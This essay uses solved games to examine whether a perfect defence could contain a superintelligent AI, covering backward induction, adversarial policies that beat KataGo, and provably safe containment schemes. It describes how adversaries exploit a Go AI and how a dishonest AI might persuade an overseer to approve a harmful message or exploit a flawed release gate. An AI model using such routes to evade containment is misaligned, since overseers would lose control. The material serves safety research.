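# Solved games as an argument that intelligence advantages have ceilings

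## What it means to solve a game

A game is solved when somebody has proved what happens if both sides play perfectly. Tic-tac-toe, for example, ends in a draw, and nobody, however clever, can beat a player who knows how to draw it. Computer scientists have also solved Connect Four and checkers, but not chess. Some people have concluded from solved games that a defence against a far more intelligent opponent could be just as unbeatable outside games. Whether that follows depends on what the proofs establish and what they assume.

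### Games, strategies and values

The easiest games to reason about have two players who take turns, a fixed set of legal moves in each position and a payoff at every ending. Both players see the whole board, nothing is random, play always stops after a finite number of moves, and whatever one side wins the other loses. Game theorists call these finite, zero-sum games of perfect information.

A strategy, in the technical sense, names a move for every position in which a player might have to choose, so someone else could follow it without making any decisions. The game value is the result (win, draw, loss or expected payoff) when both sides play perfectly. Perfect play secures at least the game value against every possible opponent, and may secure more if the opponent makes a mistake. This guarantee holds however the opponent chooses moves, whether by genius, by luck or by coin toss.

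The two definitions lean on each other, and the way out of the circle is to start from the endings. Takizawa (2024), in *Semi-Strongly solved*, writes the value of a position $p$ like this, where $M(p)$ is the set of legal moves at $p$ and $p \cdot m$ is the position after move $m$:

$$V(p) = \begin{cases} \text{the payoff at } p & \text{if the game is over at } p, \\ \max_{m \in M(p)} -V(p \cdot m) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

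Here $V$ is always the value for the player whose turn it is, with 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The minus sign is there because the turn passes to the opponent after each move, and the opponent's gain is the mover's loss.

### Backward induction with three squares left

Working a game out from its endings goes by the name of backward induction. Take this tic-tac-toe position, with Cross to move and three empty squares, marked a, b and c:

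```
 X | O | O
---+---+---
 a | X | b
---+---+---
 c | X | O
```

Cross has three moves and Nought then has two replies to each, which gives six ways for the game to finish.

| Cross plays | Nought replies | How it ends | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | Nought completes the right-hand column | Nought wins |
| a | c | Cross takes b and completes the middle row | Cross wins |
| b | a | Cross takes c, the board is full | Draw |
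| b | c | Cross takes a and completes the middle row | Cross wins |
| c | a | Cross takes b, the board is full | Draw |
| c | b | Nought completes the right-hand column | Nought wins |

We can now pass the labels up. After each of Cross's moves, Nought chooses whichever of the two labels is better for Nought, so a and c get the label "Nought wins" and b gets "draw". One step further up, Cross chooses among those three labels and takes the draw at b, so the value of the position is a draw.

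A careless player would like square a because it sets up two winning threats at once, but it loses because Nought wins before Cross can carry out either of them. A person with no feel for the game can discover this by passing the labels up the game tree, which takes the complete list of moves and the patience to go through it.

Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 positions that legal play can reach, including the empty board and counting rotated and mirrored boards separately. We can label each finished game a win, loss or draw, then work backward, labeling each earlier position with the best result the player to move can force. This labels the empty board a draw.

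### Zermelo's theorem

The same procedure works for any finite game of the kind described above. Each ending has one of three labels, and each earlier position gets its label from the positions that can follow it. Because play can't go on forever, the labels eventually reach the start. The opening position is therefore a win for the first player, a win for the second player, or a draw, regardless of which player is more gifted.

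Textbooks call this Zermelo's theorem, after the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, found that Zermelo did not use backward induction, which seems to have first appeared in a proof in von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1944 book. Zermelo defined a winning position mathematically and then asked how long a win could take. He argued that it never takes more moves than the game has positions, since a player who wins after a position repeats could have played the later move the first time. Dénes König noticed that Zermelo had assumed the losing side would also repeat itself, and László Kalmár closed this gap in a 1928–29 paper. According to Schwalbe and Walker, Kalmár's summary best expresses the three-way statement that now bears Zermelo's name.

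Amir and Evstigneev (2017), in *On Zermelo's theorem*, give a modern version of the theorem, which states that in every two-player game with complete information, alternating moves and finitely many stages, either one player has a winning strategy or both have unbeatable ones. The theorem guarantees that such a strategy exists, but it doesn't provide the strategy or establish whether the first player can force a win, the second player can, or both can avoid losing. A century after Zermelo's result, nobody knows which of these is true of chess.

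### Three grades of solution

Because a perfect strategy can exist without anyone knowing it, specialists distinguish three grades of solution. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues, 2007) describes each grade and gives an example.

An *ultra-weak* solution gives the value of the opening position but no strategy for achieving it. The standard example is Hex, in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. Hex cannot end in a draw, so one player must have a winning strategy. If it were the second player, the first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. The first player therefore has a winning strategy, but nobody knows what it is on large boards.

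With a *weak* solution comes a strategy that achieves the value from the start of the game. Go-Moku, a five-in-a-row game, has one: the first player wins, and a program can demonstrate the win against anybody. A *strong* solution gives the value and the best play for every position that can arise, including positions that only bad play would produce. Awari, an African game of sowing seeds into pits, has a solution of this grade. (Usage varies somewhat. *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) counts a game as weakly solved once its opening value is known, which others would call ultra-weak.)

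A player who follows a weak solution never does worse than the game value against any opponent, including one who plays bizarre moves that no expert would consider. But the solution doesn't guarantee that the player can take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that if one side makes a losing mistake at checkers, their proof may not show the other side how to win. The player also has to follow the strategy from the first move, because it need not cover positions that arise from the player's own mistakes.

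Takizawa has proposed a *semi-strong* grade between weak and strong. It requires the exact value of every position that can arise while at least one side plays perfectly, along with the best move there for that side. A player using a semi-strong solution does exploit the opponent's mistakes. Such a solution can be far smaller than a strong one, thousands of times smaller for Connect Four, because it omits positions that arise only when both sides have blundered.

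### What people have solved so far

James Allen and Victor Allis independently solved Connect Four in October 1988, within about two weeks of each other. In the game, players drop discs into a grid seven columns wide and six high, and the first player can force a win. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) puts the number of positions at about 4.53 × 10¹². Markus Böck, in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware* (2025), produced a strong solution as a table of wins, draws and losses. His counts for smaller boards show how fast the number of positions grows. A board seven wide and four high has 2.3 billion positions, and a fifth row raises that to 113 billion. The sixth row multiplies the total by about forty.

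Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, far too many to label one by one as a win, loss or draw. Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta worked backwards from the end of the game, labelling all positions with one piece on the board, then all with two, and so on up to ten pieces, for a total of 39 trillion positions. They also searched forwards from the opening for lines of play that reached positions in this database. Computers worked on the problem almost continuously from 1989 to 2007, with more than 200 processors running at once at the peak, and showed that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. This is a weak solution, meaning that it provides an explicit strategy that never loses with either colour.

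The forward search was possible because a proof can skip most of the tree. The three-square position above shows how one method, alpha-beta search, does this. Cross looks at square b first and finds that it draws. If Cross plays a instead, Nought can reply at b and win. That already makes a worse than b, so Cross can ignore Nought's other reply, at c. The same goes for Cross's third move, so Cross needs to check only four of the six endings. In a game with $b$ moves per position and $d$ moves in all, examining the best move first at every position cuts the work from about $b^d$ positions to about $b^{d/2}$, the square root. The checkers team needed to examine only 19 of the roughly 300 ways to play the first three moves.

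Chinook, a program from the same project, had been stronger than every human checkers player since 1996, but a better player might still have beaten it. The 2007 proof guarantees that no player can do more than draw against the solved program.

Othello is larger still, with an estimated 10²⁸ positions, and its status is less secure. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) announced a weak solution in which perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. He first listed all 2,958,551 positions with fifty empty squares that have a legal move, treating symmetrical boards as one. From these he chose 2,587 whose values would together determine the value of the opening position. He guessed each value, and a computer cluster then proved every guess correct. To do this, an existing Othello program, Edax, searched about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares to the end of the game. The whole computation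 covered about 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions.

He published this as a preprint, before any journal had refereed it. A post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Othello. Solved* (2023), accepted the result but noted that nobody had refereed or independently verified it. Yamana (2024), in *「オセロが解けた」を白黒ハッキリさせようじゃないか*, an explanatory article in the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, gave the same warning. On a forum for chess programmers, in the thread *Othello is solved (weakly)* (2023), one member doubted whether the modified Edax had switched off every shortcut that a proof must avoid. Richard Delorme, who wrote Edax, then read the modified code and approved it. His approval is some evidence for the result, but weaker evidence than rerunning the computation would give. Later papers cite Othello among the solved games, although no refereed version or independent rerun seems to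 have appeared since. The result fits what expert players already believed and is probably right, but it is not yet as well verified as the solution of checkers, for which other researchers verified some of the computations.

Programmers have strongly solved chess only for endgames with up to seven pieces on the board, kings included. Endgame tables, also called tablebases, list the value of every such position. The first complete seven-piece set took 140 terabytes, and a later format, Syzygy, takes 18.4. One position in the tables is a forced mate in 549 moves, ignoring the rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. No human could find this mate, and chess engines cannot play it correctly without consulting the table. In 2022 Marc Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position with a forced win lasting 584 moves, and longer wins may turn up because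 the eight-piece table is still incomplete.

A full game of chess starts with 32 pieces and has roughly 4.8 × 10⁴⁴ possible positions. It has not been solved in any grade. Nobody has even proved that White, who has the advantage of moving first, can avoid losing. Chess programs beat every human player, but nobody has shown that they play perfectly.

### Chance and hidden information

The method also works for games with dice or shuffled cards. When a random event comes next, a position's value is the average of the values of the positions that could follow, weighted by their probabilities, so the labels become expected payoffs. For example, 2048, a sliding-tile puzzle in which a new tile appears at random after each move, has been strongly solved on a 4-by-3 board.

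Hidden information is harder. In rock-paper-scissors each player chooses without seeing the other's choice, and every fixed choice loses to something. What rescues the notion of perfect play is deliberate randomness. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a value if players may choose their moves at random with probabilities they set in advance. Write $A$ for the table of the first player's payoffs, and $p$ and $q$ for the two players' probabilities. His minimax theorem is

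$$\max_p \min_q \; p^{\top} A q \;=\; \min_q \max_p \; p^{\top} A q \;=\; v.$$

On the left side, the first player commits to $p$, and the opponent, knowing $p$, chooses the most harmful reply. On the right side, the opponent commits first. The two sides are equal, so a player who has chosen the right probabilities loses nothing by announcing them.

In rock-paper-scissors the right probabilities are one third each. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a player who uses these probabilities against an opponent who always plays rock ties, wins and loses equally often, for an average of $(0 + 1 - 1)/3 = 0$. The average is the same against paper, scissors or any mixture. A player who instead throws rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, loses an average of a quarter of a point per round to an opponent who always plays paper. But the even mixture wins nothing on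 average, even against an opponent who plays rock every time. It is safe against an opponent who knows the probabilities, but one who can predict each throw can win every round.

Poker is the most impressive game of this type to be solved. *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2015), by Michael Bowling, Neil Burch, Michael Johanson and Oskari Tammelin, covers the two-player form of Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. A poker player cannot tell apart situations that differ only in the opponent's cards, so a strategy must give each action the same probability in all of them. Game theorists call such a group of situations an information set. The team's program played against itself repeatedly. After each round, it calculated how much better each action would have done in each information set, and raised the probability of the actions that would have done better. The average of its strategies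 over all rounds approaches an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own.

The program's strategy comes very close to perfect play but never quite reaches it, so "Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" describes the game as "essentially" weakly solved. A perfect counter-strategy would win an average of just under one thousandth of a big blind per hand from the program, where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand. That is too little for a human to detect with statistical confidence in a lifetime of play.

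Unlike the checkers strategy, which never loses a game, the poker strategy only limits the *expected* loss, the average over many hands. A player using it still loses hands constantly, and may lose for a whole evening to a beginner with good cards. The average is what matters to someone who plays for small stakes a thousand times, but a limit on it may be little comfort to someone who can afford to lose only once.

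People use solved games to argue about containment, which means keeping an AI system from affecting the world except through permitted channels, such as a screen where it can print answers. The opponent they have in mind is a superintelligence, a system far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

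## The argument that perfect play caps any opponent

Before applying the lesson of tic-tac-toe to containment, we need to know which features of the game make a perfect player unbeatable. The argument rests on four conditions:

1. The rules fix every move that either side can make.
2. The game value is not a loss for the defender.
3. The defender can carry out the perfect strategy.
4. Neither side can act outside the rules.

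If all four hold, no opponent gets more than the game value, however intelligent that opponent is.

### Why the conclusion follows

Write $u(s,t)$ for the defender's payoff when the defender uses strategy $s$ and the opponent uses strategy $t$, and write $v$ for the game value from the defender's side. By definition, a perfect strategy $s^*$ satisfies

$$u(s^*, t) \ge v \quad \text{for every strategy } t \text{ that the rules allow.}$$

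In a zero-sum game the opponent's payoff is $-u(s^*,t)$, so it can't exceed $-v$. Condition 1 specifies which strategies $t$ exist. Condition 3 means that the defender plays $s^*$, and condition 4 means that whatever the opponent does is one of those strategies. Condition 2 matters because if $v$ is at least 0, an opponent whose payoff can't exceed $-v$ can't win.

Intelligence enters only as a way of choosing $t$. A superintelligence may choose far better than a beginner, but the inequality already covers everything that either of them could choose, so the defender never has to estimate how clever the opponent is. (In games like poker, the cap applies only to the opponent's average winnings.)

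The defender also needs a single strategy that holds against every $t$, not just a separate answer to each. In rock-paper-scissors, every throw has another that beats it, but no single throw is safe against all three. Someone who has found a reply to every attack seen so far may still have no strategy that works against the next one.

### Taking the conditions away

Without condition 1, there may be no perfect strategy to find. In Nomic, a game the philosopher Peter Suber invented in 1982, players take turns proposing changes to the rules. Nobody can write out the tree of moves in advance, so there is no way to label its endings and work backwards.

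The second player in Connect Four shows why condition 2 matters. Anyone can look up a perfect strategy for this player, but it guarantees nothing better than a loss, so the result depends on the opponent's skill. A first player who opens in the middle column and makes no mistakes will win, while one who opens in one of the two columns nearest either edge lets the second player force a win. The weaker side in a lost chess endgame faces the same problem. A tablebase can show which replies delay checkmate the longest, but they can't prevent it if the opponent has the same table.

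Chess from the opening position fails condition 3, since nobody knows a perfect strategy for it. Even an ultra-weak proof that chess is a draw wouldn't supply one. For now, the best a defender can do is follow a very strong program and hope no opponent finds a flaw in its play.

Condition 4 fails when someone bribes a player to lose, drugs them, or moves a piece while the player is looking away. A player who knows the perfect strategy can still lose this way, because these actions aren't among the strategies $t$ that the inequality covers. A game can satisfy condition 1 and fail condition 4, since a list of moves can be complete without anything forcing the players to keep to it.

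### Perfect defenders and fallible ones

Condition 3 is strict, because the cap protects only a defender who plays perfectly every time. Suppose a person who knows how to draw at tic-tac-toe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making a losing mistake in each game, independent of the other games. The chance of playing a thousand games without such a mistake is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37 percent.

A more intelligent opponent is better at noticing mistakes and can also make them more likely. Every opening move in tic-tac-toe leads to a draw under perfect play. But if Cross opens in a corner, seven of Nought's eight replies lose and only the centre draws, whereas four replies draw if Cross opens in the centre or in the middle of an edge. The difference doesn't matter to a Nought who never errs, but it makes the corner the better opening against one who is tired or careless. The labels in a solution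 record only the result under perfect play, so they don't show how easy a position is to get wrong.

So the opponent's intelligence is irrelevant only when the defender's error rate is zero. Otherwise, it matters more the longer the contest lasts and the more freedom the opponent has to choose the conditions.

### Tasks too easy and tasks too hard

In an online forum discussion about the value of being smarter, one commenter remarked that a human can draw at tic-tac-toe even against AIXI. AIXI, which no computer could run, is the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. It considers every computable explanation of what it observes, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The commenter explicitly stated condition 4, that the game had to stay confined to the board.

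The same commenter did not find this reassuring about AI. They argued that tic-tac-toe has so few positions that intelligence stops helping past a low threshold, and that chess might have a higher threshold. They said the physical world offers vastly more options, and compared humans in it to a small child still learning the rules of chess. Another participant replied that the value of an intelligence advantage also depends on how much information and freedom of action a player has. For instance, someone much smarter than a meteorologist would still struggle to give a better forecast of the weather on a particular day next year.

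Heninger and Johnson (2023), researchers at AI Impacts, develop that reply further in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*. They ask how much "headroom" there is above human ability, meaning how much better than us anything could be at a given task. Headroom can be small because a task is so easy that humans already do it almost perfectly, as with tic-tac-toe, or because it is so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do it well. They concentrate on hard tasks, especially predicting chaotic systems, in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather simulations, for example, do worse after about ten days than a guess based on the historical climate.

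AI Impacts works through a simplified game of pinball in which a ball bounces without friction among three round disks. Each disk has radius $R$, and neighbouring disks are at least a distance $L$ apart. Imagine two balls on parallel paths separated by a tiny distance $d$. They strike a curved surface at slightly different angles and leave in slightly different directions, so by the next disk the gap has grown to at least

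$$d' = \frac{2L}{R}\, d.$$

With $R = 2$ cm and $L = 5$ cm, the gap grows at least fivefold per bounce. If the initial uncertainty is the width of an atom, about $10^{-10}$ m, then after twelve bounces it is $5^{12} \times 10^{-10}$ m, or about 2.4 cm. This is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can tell whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics rules out placing the ball much more precisely than an atom's width, so extra intelligence can't extend the prediction by more than a bounce or so.

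This ceiling is real, and it doesn't require anyone to play perfectly. But it limits prediction, and an opponent can often win without predicting what nobody can predict. The pinball page itself points out that professional players keep the ball away from the chaotic part of the table by catching it on the flippers and sending it up ramps that reliably return it. Commenters made a similar objection to Heninger and Johnson, noting that people cope with unpredictable weather by preparing for whatever comes. Heninger and Johnson also suggest that chaos in the brain might make humans harder to manipulate. That may be true of precise, long-term control, but, as another commenter replied, ordinary con artists manipulate people without such precision.

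Only easy tasks give a defender the guarantee that the four conditions describe. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the human already plays perfectly. A low ceiling on a hard task limits both sides, but either side could still outperform the other below that ceiling.

### Very strong play in Go

A defender without a perfect strategy could still try to play so well that no opponent could plausibly do better. Some chess players suspect that the best programs, which mostly draw with each other, could already draw against a perfect opponent. Go offers a way to test this idea. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture groups of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to them. The game has roughly $10^{172}$ possible positions and nobody has solved it on the full board, but programs have been far stronger than any human for years. An opponent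 inside the game can only place stones or pass, so conditions 1 and 4 hold, and an experiment can isolate condition 3.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). KataGo learned by playing against itself. It picks moves by combining a neural network's output with a search through possible continuations, and "visits" measure how much it searches before each move. The team trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could get the KataGo network's evaluation of any position but had no access to the network's weights.

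Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It induced KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on a technicality of the scoring rules. The team then restricted when KataGo could pass, and the adversary lost all of its next thousand games. They trained a new adversary against the patched program, and it learned to get KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surround the ring from outside and capture it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

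The ring attack won 97.3 percent of a thousand games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits, where the program is already much stronger than the best humans. More search lowered the attack's win rate, but in matches of 50 games it still won 82 percent at a million visits and 72 percent at ten million. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on good consumer hardware. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, lists positions from these games in which KataGo still missed the correct move after a billion visits.

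The adversary loses to human amateurs, who have no chance against KataGo in normal play. A Go expert who co-wrote the paper learned the ring attack from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90 percent of games. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. By contrast, when the South Korean star Shin Jin-seo beat KataGo two games to one in 2026, apparently without such a trick, he needed a two-stone handicap in his favour.

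KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's training games from positions with rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning against the new networks, except when KataGo searched very little. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against one of the new networks, and it won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

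In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) made the most thorough attempt so far to fix the weakness. They tested Wu's ongoing extra training and two defences of their own. In one, they alternated nine times between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's type of neural network, which combines information from small local patches of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each defended program. Every program in this table used 65,536 visits per move.

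| Defence | Games won by a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|
| Extra training on ring positions (KataGo's May 2024 network) | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 78% |

After nine rounds, the defended program beat every adversary except the newest, which was trained with about a quarter as much computing power as the defence. Another adversary, trained with less than 5 percent as much, won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar decline for an attack on KataGo's December 2023 network, from 65 percent at 4,096 visits to 27 percent at 65,536. The defences therefore increased the computing power needed for attacks, and heavy search made some attacks unreliable.

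Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness unrelated to rings. In what they call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits.

In a forum discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu offered an explanation for why the holes keep reappearing. Fights involving rings come in an enormous number of varieties, depending on factors such as the size of the ring, what is inside it and how the surrounding groups stand. They rarely come up when the program plays itself, so it gets little practice at them, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. Each adversary finds only one or two varieties that work, because it needs no more, so training against it repairs those and leaves many others. Tseng and colleagues found that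 defending against any fixed attack was easy, but none of their defences held against an attacker that was free to train again.

Later work has reduced the problem further. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) describes a network that mixes the two architectures and tests it on 24 games from the original attack. The attack's success rate fell from about 70 percent with a conventional network to about 24 percent. But the test used the 2022 adversary, and the earlier defences also looked good until somebody trained a new adversary. Nobody seems to have published a new attack on KataGo's 2025 or 2026 networks, so we don't know how vulnerable the current program is.

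Even on a 9-by-9 Go board, strong analysis does not amount to proof. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the opening lines KataGo evaluated as draws in 2024 were still evaluated as draws two years later, but its evaluations of some other variations had changed substantially.

These attacks worked because KataGo doesn't play perfectly, so they aren't evidence against the cap, which applies only to perfect play. An adversary trained in the same way against the solved checkers program could not win a game, provided that the proof is right and the program follows it. The attacks do undermine the fallback, because they show that KataGo's long record of beating everyone was poor evidence that nobody could beat it. KataGo had been public since 2019 and many professionals had studied with it, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before.

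### Knowing the machine's strategy

The KataGo adversaries also bear on a different argument for a cap, based on what the defender knows about the opponent. In *Exploring the constraints on artificial general intelligence*, Ismail (2024) proves that four assumptions about a human and a machine can't all be true. Roughly, they are that the machine outperforms the human, that the human has access to the machine's strategy, that the players are rational, and that the machine can't predict what the human will do. Any three are consistent.

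Rock-paper-scissors shows how the clash arises. A human who knows that the machine plays rock too often can win on average by playing paper, so the machine's safest choice is to pick each throw at random with equal probability, which only breaks even on average. The machine could do better only by predicting the human's throws, and the last assumption rules that out. So the machine can't be superhuman at this game, no matter how intelligent it is.

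The theorem is sound, but it doesn't by itself cap anything. Someone who expects machines to outperform us can accept it and still conclude that its assumptions will fail, because people will be predictable or won't have access to the machine's strategy. Ismail's own recommendations aim to protect these assumptions. He wants policymakers to control access to certain human data, so that people stay hard to predict, and to give selected researchers access to work on superhuman machines.

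In the Go experiments, such access let a program that plays worse than an amateur beat the superhuman KataGo by practising against an exact copy. Anyone could download KataGo, but finding the ring attack still took the equivalent of more than 2,200 days of computation on a single graphics processor. Wang and colleagues also assumed that KataGo wouldn't change while they trained against it. If an opponent kept learning, the copy would go out of date, and Tseng and colleagues suggest continued learning as a possible defence for Go programs.

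A defender facing a superintelligence would therefore need an accurate copy of its strategy, enough computing power to find a good reply, and some assurance that the strategy hadn't changed in the meantime. Even then, if the opponent played perfectly, the best reply would secure only the game value, which the strategy for a solved game guarantees without any information about the opponent.

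## The case that containment can be made a closed problem

Some researchers want the same assurance against a superintelligence that a perfect tic-tac-toe player has against any opponent. They hope to make containment a closed problem, meaning a security problem where we can prove that a defence holds against everything the opponent can do.

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make the boldest case that containment can be made a closed problem. They argue that no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They don't think testing gives the same assurance, because a test can reveal a flaw but can't show that none are left. The attacks on KataGo support this point, since they exposed flaws that its superhuman play had not revealed.

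### Who writes what

Their scheme has four steps:

1. People write a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. AI may help them notice what they have left out.
2. An AI that nobody has to trust writes a program, along with a proof that the program meets the specification.
3. A small checking program, written by people, goes through the proof and accepts or rejects it.
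4. The hardware runs the program only if the checker has accepted its proof.

George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with its own proof, in the 1990s as a way to run a program without trusting whoever wrote it. His early applications covered modest properties such as type safety, which roughly means that a program never treats one kind of data as another. Tegmark and Omohundro think AI can extend the method to properties whose proofs are too complex for people to find.

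Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the finished programs generally won't be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. A network would discover how to do a task, and an AI would then rewrite the method as ordinary code, either directly or with tools from mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute internally. They argue that the rewritten code need not perform worse, because neural networks are powerful due to how easily they learn rather than how they run after training. This is the most speculative part of the scheme. Nobody appears to have converted a large language model into code that a checker could handle.

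The scheme also covers physical actions. A drone, a DNA synthesiser or a factory machine would contain secure hardware that requires a proof before the device acts. Tegmark and Omohundro give the example of terrorists who use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it by drone. The terrorists would have to get past every check: the design software would not output a virus without a proof that it was safe for people, the chips would not run uncertified software, and neither the synthesiser nor the drones would operate without proofs of their own.

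A dishonest AI gains nothing by submitting a false proof, because the checker rejects it. If the AI can't find a proof at all, the program doesn't run. In both cases people stay in control, though they go without a program they might have wanted.

### Finding a proof and checking one

It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 and 97 do. Proofs are also harder to find than to check. A formal proof is a list of statements, each either an axiom or a consequence of earlier lines by a fixed rule. The checker confirms this for each line, so a proof twice as long takes about twice as much work to check.

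Finding a proof is a much larger task than checking one. If a proof is a string of $n$ symbols and each can take two values, there are $2^n$ candidates, and every extra symbol doubles the number. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, a system for writing formal mathematics, whose checker is only 300 lines long and can check proofs in the standard foundations of mathematics. A programmer could read the entire checker in an afternoon, and nobody needs to understand the proofs themselves.

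Condition 3 of the solved-game argument requires the defender to carry out a perfect strategy. The designers of a containment system can ask a more intelligent AI to find one, even an AI they suspect of working against them, and then check the strategy it gives them.

However, a long proof can still take a lot of computation to check. Rechecking the whole solution of checkers, for instance, would be a large computation. The scheme therefore needs systems with a reasonably short proof of safety. Engineers often get one by finding an invariant, a fact that is true at the start and that no step can make false.

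### A gate with one forbidden output

Suppose an AI can send messages to the outside world only through a gate, and the gate must never release a message that a human hasn't approved. It holds at most one message at a time and can be in three states:

- **Empty:** it holds no message and is shut.
- **Pending:** it holds an unapproved message and is shut.
- **Cleared:** it holds an approved message and is open.

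There are four possible inputs. The AI can submit a message or ask to release the one in the gate, and the human can approve or reject it. This table gives the next state for every combination of state and input.

| State | AI submits | Human approves | Human rejects | AI asks for release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Pending | Empty | Empty | Empty |
| Pending | Pending (new message ignored) | Cleared | Empty | Pending |
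| Cleared | Cleared (new message ignored) | Cleared | Empty | Empty, and the approved message goes out |

The forbidden output could occur only in a fourth state, Breach, in which the gate is open and holds an unapproved message. The invariant is that the gate is not in Breach. To prove it, write $s_0$ for the starting state, $T(s,a)$ for the state that follows $s$ after input $a$, and $I$ for the set {Empty, Pending, Cleared}. We need to check two things:

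$$s_0 \in I, \qquad \text{and if } s \in I \text{ then } T(s,a) \in I \text{ for every input } a.$$

The gate starts Empty, which is in $I$. All twelve entries in the table are also in $I$, so the gate stays in $I$ after any number of inputs. It never reaches Breach, and no unapproved message goes out.

There are more than a trillion sequences of twenty inputs, and the proof covers them all by checking twelve entries. It also covers every choice by the human, but an AI that persuades the human to approve a harmful message has stayed within the rules.

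A small change to the Cleared gate would break the proof. If the gate accepted a new message in place of the old one and stayed open, an AI could submit something harmless, wait for approval, swap in something harmful and ask for its release. Testers might miss this if they never submitted a message between approval and release. Checking the proof would reveal it, because the entry for "Cleared, AI submits" would now be Breach, making the claim about $T(s,a)$ false.

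### How the scheme meets the four conditions

On paper, the gate satisfies all four conditions for an unbeatable player. Its table lists every move, which meets condition 1. The proof shows that the opponent can't force the forbidden output, so the game value is not a loss for the gate, which meets condition 2. Condition 3 requires only that the gate follow the table, and unlike a person, it doesn't get tired.

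Designers also have more control over condition 2 than the second player in Connect Four does. If they can't prove a gate safe, they can remove features until they can, or decide not to build it.

To meet condition 4, that nobody can act outside the rules, Tegmark and Omohundro rely on what they call provably compliant hardware. A chip of this kind could not run a program without an accepted proof, and they compare its guarantees to "immutable laws of physics". The chips would sit in shielded devices with sensors for temperature, radiation, movement and other signs of tampering, and would erase their cryptographic keys if anyone tried to open them.

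Such hardware doesn't exist yet, and Tegmark and Omohundro list its design as an open problem. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, and they accept that an attacker with enough energy can probably destroy any device. Critics doubt that a proof can cover a physical object.

Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of inputs must violate it, and a sufficiently powerful AI may find that sequence. For the gate, we could list every state it can reach, and the list would either be a proof of safety or include a breach. For a real computer, the list would be far too long to write down, and a shorter proof may not exist, so a system might be safe without anyone ever managing to prove it. Similarly, Zermelo's theorem establishes that chess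 has a definite result under perfect play, but nobody has worked out what that result is.

### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues described a broader family of methods that they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- The *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- The *specification* describes mathematically which effects are acceptable.
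- The *verifier* produces a proof certificate, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

For the gate, the table is the world model, the ban on releasing unapproved messages is the specification, and whoever or whatever checks the twelve entries is the verifier.

Most real systems involve chance, so the guarantee may have to be a limit on probability. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, gives the example of limiting the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. One way to write this is

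$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{the system acts}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{it does nothing}) \le \varepsilon.$$

This is closer to the solution of poker than to that of checkers, since it allows an occasional loss. How reassuring it is depends on $\varepsilon$ and on how often people use the system, because small risks add up over many uses.

Systems such as power grids change continuously, so no table can list their states. Engineers can still look for a certificate that does the same job as the gate's invariant. The classic example is a Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number, rather like its energy. If the number always falls until the system reaches its resting state, the system must settle there. Ammann describes recent work in which researchers train a neural network to supply the function. They then use a small trusted checker to confirm that the function has the required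 property, so people need not understand how the network found it.

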